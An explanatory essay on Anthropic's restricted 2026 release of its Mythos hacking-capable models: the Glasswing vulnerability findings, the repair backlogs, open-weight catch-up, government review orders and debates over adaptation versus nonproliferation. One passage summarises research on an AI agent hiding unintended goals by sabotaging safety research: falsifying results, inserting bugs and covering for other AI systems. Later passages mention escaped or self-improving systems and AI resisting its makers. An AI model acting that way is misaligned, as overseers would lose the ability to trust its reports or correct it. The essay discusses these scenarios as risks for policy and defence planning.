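On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to put the model on general sale. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it provided the model for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

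After using up their credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote, which was expensive for an AI model. A copy writing 10 tokens a second would cost $4.50 an hour, or $13.50 if it also read ten tokens for every one it wrote. A real search might run thousands of copies and cost a lot in total, but each copy would still cost far less per hour than a security expert.

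The price gap, as usually measured against a skilled wage, had therefore closed before the public heard of the model. Anthropic chose to keep the access gap open, saying that nobody, including Anthropic, had yet built safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing such a model.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, pointed out the same day that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. Maintainers of Linux and curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already described a recent surge in AI-written reports about flaws in their code, many of them correct.

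### How access widened

Anthropic widened access in stages. It replaced Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model, and sold the public a version called Fable 5 that refuses most hacking work.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use models of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The general public (Fable 5) and existing Mythos users (Mythos 5) |
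| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, after a US government order |
| Late June | Organisations the government had approved (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The general public again (Fable 5) |
| 21 August | Business customers, who could have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| 6 October | Security professionals who passed Anthropic's checks, in three tiers of access |

The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its safeguards kept everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology.

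The trade publication VKTR reports that both new models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. After two months, a slightly better model thus cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, but the group allowed to use its full hacking ability stayed small.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was a party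 to the dispute, so its description of the jailbreak is not neutral.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

The order worked within hours because the models ran only on computers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled. No government could have recalled an open-weight model this way. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from hospitals and utilities that were using it for defence, and they had to rely on other models until officials let them use it again.

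In August Anthropic found a way to share Mythos's results more widely than the model itself, through a service that scans code for flaws. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from letting users give the model instructions. Customers of the service get a list of flaws in code they own, with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos for an attack.

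### How far ahead Mythos was

Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027.

OpenAI was already close to matching Mythos Preview. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, both went well beyond AISI's earlier trends for hacking ability. Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was just as capable as Mythos and that OpenAI had put it on sale without causing a disaster.

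Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

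Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance at finding flaws. Recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also jumped, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code.

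Some of what defenders gained under Glasswing probably came from money and attention, and they could have had it earlier with weaker models. Anthropic mainly withheld from attackers the ability to exploit flaws, and there is strong evidence that Mythos was much better at this than earlier models. Epoch also credited Mythos with fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check its findings a good deal of time.

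Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 was a few months behind Mythos, although some people claimed in June that it had already caught up. AISI and CAISI found that it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.6. In an Anthropic experiment that Willison quotes, Opus 4.6 turned a set of browser flaws into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, while GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through one of them.

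Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is the one that crossed the threshold. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) implies that the model's weights were public by about the start of September. That is five months after Glasswing began and three months after Anthropic's forecast, so the first open equivalent arrived before the forecast period had started. Lambert says he is not a security expert, and the forecast referred to "many" companies, while GLM-5.3 comes from one. Still, Epoch AI's October estimate that open models trailed by six to seven months at hacking implies nearly the same date.

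### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders therefore had about five months. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

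Nobody outside these companies can check how many flaws they fixed in their own software, but Anthropic publishes figures for open-source software, along with a ledger that has one coded entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures for reports and fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has checked the numbers since. The September column below comes from his article *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and most of the November column comes from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

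| Open-source software, running totals | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers, according to Anthropic | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | Not counted | 202 | 217 |

People have argued over the two rows for fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's count from the ledger: 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported. Garrity stresses in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, and calls the record "a staggering failure".

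Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and concluded that VulnCheck's individual numbers are right but that using 217 understates the rate of repair. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. By that measure, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in the two months when the ledger gained 15. Even so, they had fixed only 12% of what Anthropic had reported. A fix also protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic does not count installations.

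The monthly rates are more worrying. Maintainers fixed slightly under 100 of these flaws a month from May to September and slightly over 100 a month from September to November, even though Anthropic's reports rose from about 200 a month to about 1,400 between those periods. At 100 fixes a month, clearing the 4,458 reports still open in November would take almost four years.

That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because many of the reports were only weeks old and the industry normally allows 90 days before details become public. Some of the reports will also turn out not to describe real flaws. But the steady rate suggests that maintainers were already doing as much as they could.

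In May, several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by then, they had fixed 75.

### Where the work got stuck

Checking findings before reporting them to maintainers was also slow. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each finding and judge how serious it is. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers through this route. Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they have not had the capacity to report.

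Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. By November, the ledger had more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates, up from 2 in September. If the number rose because others were finding the flaws first, withholding is a weaker strategy, since attackers can search the same code.

Anthropic bypassed the queue by sending another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. In October it also launched a service that lets projects request a scan and sort the results themselves. These steps moved much of the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided.

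Poor severity ratings make the sorting harder. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. When nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings don't help a volunteer with time for five repairs a month choose the five that matter.

Organisations that own the code they scan have done far better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning service for businesses, customers used it to fix over 2,100 flaws, though the service ran on a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic says this is because these companies were repairing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and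 a formal reporting process.

Mythos Preview could write fixes as well as find flaws, and many partners used it to do both. Someone who knows the software still has to decide whether a fix is right and whether it breaks anything else. The time before the first comparable open model appeared seems to have been long enough to do a lot of good where companies could assign paid staff to review fixes, but most of the work was still unfinished where it fell to a few volunteers.

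### What attackers did with the flaws

Glasswing was a small part of a much larger rise in recorded software flaws. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a separate count of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher thought AI-assisted searching accounted for most of the increase. Garrity could attribute only 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total.

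The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. Because the total number of flaws has about doubled, that share implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with about 670 in 2025. Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

Google attributes the increase mainly to attackers more quickly exploiting flaws that software makers have already disclosed, rather than to a surge in previously unknown flaws. Delays in installing fixes are therefore more dangerous than before. Publishing thousands of fixes helps defenders, but it can also help attackers, who can study them too.

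Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws that Garrity credits to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if reporting flaws privately and fixing them before publication had worked, so one can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

The most severe test so far came in October, when a run of critical flaws in widely used software became public, including one in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. People began to call the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the teams who respond to attacks were under strain, and Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working. Most of the news was about disclosures, though, and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw before an attacker did. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals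 after a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but Lambert notes that the industry suffered large hacks long before AI could help with them.

A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos as an open-weight model in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. After October he largely stood by this, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, though he still thought talk of outright disaster had gone too far.

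His original argument has a gap that the October news does not fill. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months searching the world's most important software for flaws with a model of similar strength. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would have done in April, when Firefox still had 271 flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. But attackers may have needed only a few good flaws, and thousands remained. In November, at least two months after anyone could first download GLM-5.3, seven-eighths of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed.

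## What safety work could use the period, and can it be made longer?

Anthropic and its partners spent their five months with Mythos mainly on finding and repairing software flaws. People could also do other safety work while a system is still expensive, and how soon they can start depends largely on whether they need access to the system. Studying a new AI system requires access, so it can't begin until the system exists. Preparing hospitals or power companies for attacks takes money, staff and some warning, but often doesn't require access, so it can begin much earlier.

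### Studying the system itself

Developers usually start by testing what a new system can do. Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview runs to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. In biology, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic ran uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Anthropic also tested how much the model could do without supervision, ran an internal survey, and gave examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

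It is harder to find out whether training has given a system goals its makers did not intend. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent with such goals could hide them by sabotaging safety research. The agent might falsify experimental results, put bugs in the code, or fail to report bad behaviour by other AI systems it was used to judge. The paper advises developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. People would then have to do much of the checking themselves, which limits how far extra copies of an AI system could speed it up.

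Researchers can look for unintended goals by watching what a system does when it has a chance to cheat, or by examining the calculations inside it. The second method requires the model's weights, which only the developer has while the access gap is open. Outsiders who rent the model over the internet can only watch its behaviour. So while one company keeps an expensive system to itself, its safety staff have time to study it, but most other researchers have very little to work with.

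Ord's Forethought essay also proposes demonstrating expensive early systems to world leaders. He fears that if policymakers can't try the best models, they won't consider stronger policies, and the eventual release will come as a bigger shock. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing. The timing gives Ord's idea some support but doesn't prove that Mythos prompted the order.

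### Expensive tests as a preview

A thorough test of today's best system can also show what cheap systems will do later. In a short talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) noted that reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, and that the price of any given level of performance then falls quickly. Testers who spend heavily now can therefore see roughly what ordinary users will be able to afford in a year or two. If nobody pays for such tests, the effects of cheap copies will be hard to foresee.

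The formula for the price gap also shows how far ahead testers can see, if *R* is their spending on each task divided by an ordinary user's. Prices usually fall 5- to 10-fold a year, so testers who spend ten times as much can see what will be affordable in 12 to 17 months, and those who spend 100 times as much can see between two and three years ahead. OpenAI's most expensive o3 run gave more than a year's notice that solving ARC-AGI puzzles would become cheap.

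An expensive test can reveal that an ability is coming, but a poor result doesn't rule it out, because some abilities appear only in a new model.

Thorough tests are also getting more expensive, partly because testers need longer tasks to find a model's limit, and a person has to do each task to establish how long it takes. Paying engineers $120 an hour to attempt 100 tasks once each costs $324,000 if each task takes 27 hours, about the limit of the best public models in November 2026. If time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, then by November 2027 the same exercise will cost over $3 million. Computing is cheaper. Redwood estimates that a model's attempt costs 3% as much as a person's, so ten attempts at each task would cost about $97,000, but that cost would grow at the same rate.

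In May 2025, Cottier thought timely and thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. Even $10 million would be about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but few university groups could afford it. Unless governments or foundations fund the testing, the companies that build the systems will do most of it.

### Who could check the first systems

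The American government has begun to do some checking. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on companies to volunteer. It asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess a leading model before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the signing because of concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final version had the shorter period.

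The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codes, runs the classified tests. If a model is good enough at hacking, officials can class it as a "covered frontier model". California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* says the developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure. This is a short adaptation buffer before release, much like Project Glasswing, except that the government helps choose the participants.

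The details of the White House's scheme for testing AI models are secret. President Trump's executive order told agencies to design the scheme by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). An official said in August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the scheme covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with other governments.

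The answer on sharing matters because Britain's AISI has done some of the best public testing of hacking ability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the institute had been unable to test leading models before release, reportedly in part because it was difficult to coordinate with similar institutes abroad.

Outside auditors could provide a second check on safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, agreed in early December to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These controls should ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's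 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor could be more useful than a government review that starts 30 days before release, because a company can show an auditor models that it uses only internally. Whether the company shows the auditor those models matters more than when it hires the auditor. Auditors who depend on a company for access, and probably for their fee, may face the same limits as METR, which could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.

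### Preparing the rest of society

Much of the useful work has to happen outside AI companies. Toner wants governments to treat a new frontier capability as advance notice of what attackers will soon be able to do. Her suggestions for defending against hacking include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For engineered diseases, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and building the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

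Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by where they act in a five-step chain that leads to harm from AI. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Withholding a model or adding safeguards acts on the first two steps. Adaptation assumes the capability has spread and acts on the last three. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or riskier for the user, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

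The table gives some of their examples for hacking and loss of control. Its disease column sorts Toner's examples into the same scheme.

| | Attack on infrastructure | Engineered disease | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance** | International agreements to catch and prosecute attackers | Screening DNA orders | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions |
| **Defence** | Repairing software, sharing warnings between organisations | Protective equipment, disease monitoring | Human approval of decisions, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
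| **Remedy** | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments | Removing harmful AI systems from important roles |

Defences and remedies often work regardless of which AI an attacker uses. A hospital with its own generator can keep running through a power cut whether the attacker used Mythos, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Such measures are good value when new capabilities arrive every few months, because the hospital doesn't have to buy a new generator for each one.

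Researchers disagree about whether adaptation can also help with loss of control. Toner limits her argument to misuse. Bernardi and colleagues extend theirs to loss of control, but they consider a gradual scenario in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them better. Every measure they list for this scenario depends on people still being able to overrule the AI, which might not be possible if a system resisted its makers. Ord's hope of studying early systems for safety applies more directly to that case.

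### How long the work takes

After a model's release, outsiders have probably needed about six to twelve months to get a comparable capability. A price gap, where there is one, might last one to two years. The table compares those periods with the time various measures have taken or their planners expect them to take.

| Measure | Time needed | Fits in 6 months? | Fits in 12 months? | Fits in 24 months? | Basis |
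|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair one serious flaw in open-source software | 2 weeks on average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repairs of Mythos findings up to May 2026 |
| Government review of one model | Up to 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cameron |
| Set up a voluntary government testing scheme | About 2 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Latham & Watkins and CBS News |
| Hire outside auditors | About 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deadline in Stan |
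| Adopt minimum internal standards | About 4 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deadline in Stan |
| Pass an urgent national law | About 7 months | No | Yes | Yes | US atomic energy law, 1945–46 |
| Agree on international controls | No agreement after 16 months | No | No | Unknown | Talks that ended in the failure of the Baruch Plan |
| Put most company safety practices in place | Over 2 years | No | No | No | Clymer and colleagues |
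| Secure AI software against the most capable attackers | Years | No | No | Doubtful | Clymer and colleagues |
| Clear the open-source repair backlog | Almost 4 years at the recent rate | No | No | No | Anthropic's figures to November 2026 |
| Screen DNA orders, stockpile equipment, plan recovery | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Toner and Bernardi and colleagues give none |

Most of the quick measures are only first steps. A company can hire an auditor in three months, but the auditor must then do the audit. A single software flaw takes two weeks to repair, but thousands of them overwhelm the volunteers who do the repairs. Paid staff can work much faster, as Mozilla showed with Firefox. Gwern (2026) notes in *May 2026 News* that the browser had more security bugs in April 2026 than in the previous 15 months combined.

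The missing estimates for biology are a serious gap, because an engineered disease is among the dangers for which a single successful attack would do the most harm. Some of the work on Toner's list should be quick, such as government purchases of masks that factories already make. Developing a universal flu vaccine, which is also on the list, would take much longer. But without estimates, nobody can say whether six months would be enough for even the simpler measures.

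The figure of over two years is weak evidence too. Clymer and colleagues give it in one sentence, without a breakdown, in an April 2025 paper that urges developers to start immediately. Their urgency looks reasonable in hindsight. They projected that AI agents might be able to do a full working week of software engineering by early 2027, and METR's trend would reach 40-hour tasks that January. If the figure is right, a company that started preparing the day the paper appeared would still be several months from finishing by then.

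People are often slow to act even when they know what to do. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. They blame such delays on poor public understanding, institutions that lack the money or skill to respond, and poor coordination between countries. More time before cheap copies arrive would help with weak institutions only if somebody used it to build them up.

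A measure that takes longer to build than the costly period lasts can still be ready in time if people start early. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as one of two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. If a defence takes 24 months to build and outsiders catch up within six months of a model's release, the defence's builders need 18 months' warning of that release.

Forecasting 18 months ahead would be hard. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete, known as their time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. Forecasters would therefore have to predict what a system could do after five doublings, when it can complete tasks 32 times as long. On that trend, 18 months before models managed 27-hour tasks, the best models could only do tasks of less than an hour.

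Forecasters don't need that much precision about every danger, though. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws had spread. Toner thought one biological danger was already foreseeable when she wrote. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. She thought the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun.

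### How the time could go to waste

An expensive system helps with preparation only if somebody outside the company knows about it. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those a company used internally. Ord makes a similar point about the European Union's AI Act, which at the time required oversight of the largest models only when a company deployed them. The American review of 2026 also takes place shortly before release. A company could use a system internally for a year without triggering any of these checks.

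Governments could fix this by requiring disclosure. Ord wants companies to be required to report their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from new capabilities, including those of internal models. They suggest that officials could continuously test internal models and interview technical staff, and might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. These remedies are practical, but most depend on a new law or the company's honesty.

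Even a company that reports everything may use its scarce copies of a new system to speed up AI research. Each copy it assigns to safety is one fewer working on its next model, and it has a strong incentive to prioritise that model when competitors are close behind. Clymer and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies towards handing most of their software research to AI agents.

Testing needs only a small share of those copies. If 200 copies, or 4% of the total, worked at human speed, they could attempt 100 tasks ten times each in about six days, even if each task would take a person 27 hours. At a tenth of human speed, they would need eight weeks. Using the system for safety research conflicts most with the company's own progress, because researchers could always use more copies. A regulator or an auditor could ask what share of the copies works on safety, which would at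 least show how the company has chosen to divide them.

High running costs also don't prevent harm that takes only one copy. Toner accepts that a single attack could be catastrophic. Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen or escaped system might keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous months or years later. High costs would slow such a system but might not stop it. Protection depends on security at the developer and on defences that work even against an attacker who already has a copy. Developer security takes years to build, so work on it has to begin before the dangerous system exists.

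Finally, later cheap systems will be different models from the expensive one that researchers studied. One might come from a rival or from distillation, and it could have different goals or lack the same safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with a model's weights can remove some safeguards cheaply. Researchers could reuse their methods for detecting hidden goals, but they would have to rerun the tests on each new model.

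Findings about the first system's abilities should carry over to cheap copies better than findings about its safeguards. If the first system can break into a water company's network, the company should expect a cheap successor to manage it eventually, though perhaps less reliably than test scores suggest. Repairs carry over best, because neither model can use a flaw the company has fixed. So if time is short, work on defences is a safer choice than detailed study of one model's safeguards, at least against misuse. For loss of control, there is less choice about studying the expensive first system, because the main danger may come from it.

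### Short delays or lasting restrictions

Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by using limited, targeted means to delay the spread of a capability. She supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an open equivalent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further. By Toner's account, they want to keep AI that could do catastrophic harm away from malicious actors indefinitely. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

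Toner agrees with much of their diagnosis but thinks lasting nonproliferation would fail. She asks readers to imagine a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Bombs never became that easy to make, but the computing needed for a given AI capability does keep falling. A fixed restriction would therefore have to cover more people each year, becoming more intrusive and less effective.

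The computer scientist Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden, because society has had less practice with weaker versions of the danger and the restriction might fail all at once. He makes the point briefly in a slide presentation and gives no evidence. The objection applies mainly when nobody uses the delay to prepare. Mozilla spent the Glasswing period repairing Firefox, which made a later shock smaller.

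Much of the dispute depends on whether a workable defence exists. If software companies can repair their code, a delay of a year may be enough, and longer restrictions add burdens for little benefit. If no defence against some engineered disease would be ready for a decade, a one-year delay only postpones the problem, and the case for trying to restrict access for as long as possible is stronger. Toner's strategy also depends on dangers arriving slowly enough to handle. She says she doesn't like society's chances if several new kinds of misuse appear within a few years, together with economic disruption and AI systems that might escape control. That possibility is hard to dismiss when there is a new capability to prepare for every few months.

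The two sides may disagree less in practice than it sounds. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two and give defenders time to prepare. She also thinks export controls on chips could reduce the number of organizations able to build the huge clusters that train frontier models, though they can't stop somebody from running a small model on eight chips in a basement.

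### What chip rules might add

The United States is now testing how much delay chip controls can cause. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies had rented such computing to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses that computing entirely.

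If Moonshot's models stay as close to the frontier on release day as before, adding time between its releases lengthens the access gap by about half that time on average. Suppose an American company releases a new capability at a random point in Moonshot's schedule. With six months between Moonshot's releases, the average wait for the next one is three months. With a year between them, it is six months, so the slower schedule adds about three months. It would add more if a shortage of chips also made Moonshot's models weaker, and less if another open-weight developer released the capability first.

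The fall in training costs gives another estimate. If costs fall sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that lost half its computing would need about five months of further efficiency gains to make up for it, and one that lost nine-tenths would need about 15 months. Both estimates suggest that the rule could plausibly add between a few months and a little over a year, which is significant when the whole access gap has been about six months.

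Chip rules also work alongside companies' own measures. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of the Business Times' sources said the release was delayed partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new chip rule could push it into early 2027 or later. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent had also announced a delay to its next model. The rule was only about a week old when these reports appeared, so they are better evidence about earlier chip controls and the new safeguards than about the rule's effect.

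Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. The rule also doesn't affect open-weight models that are already public or stop developers in other countries from publishing new ones.

### The cost of leaving powerful systems in few hands

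Any delay also keeps a capability away from people who would use it well, including defenders. *The Mythos Boomerang* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 organisations to roughly 120. Anthropic added about 150 in June, but the block delayed some of them by weeks when defenders had only about five months. Bernardi and colleagues say that removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists who work on diseases. They add that publishing a model's weights helps outsiders examine it, so a longer access gap can reduce independent safety research.

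Concentrated control also carries political risks. Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would concentrate corporate and government power and leave society less resilient. Conner calls the American testing scheme a "de facto" licensing system. If that is accurate, officials can influence who gets the most capable models, and when, under rules the public had not seen by mid-October. The company that holds such a model can also use it to build the next one while its competitors and critics wait.

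These drawbacks grow with time. A legitimate user loses three months' work in a three-month delay, while a restriction with no end date could leave a few companies and officials permanently ahead of everyone else. The benefit of delay grows only while people are still building defences. For dangers that can be repaired, such as software flaws, this favours Toner's approach of short delays with a definite task to finish.

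The right response is less clear for a system that could quickly improve itself until it was able to cause deaths on a huge scale. Clymer and colleagues say that wider access to AI can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power, and that they don't know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They still favour caution at that point, until someone has shown that society could withstand a catastrophic attack.
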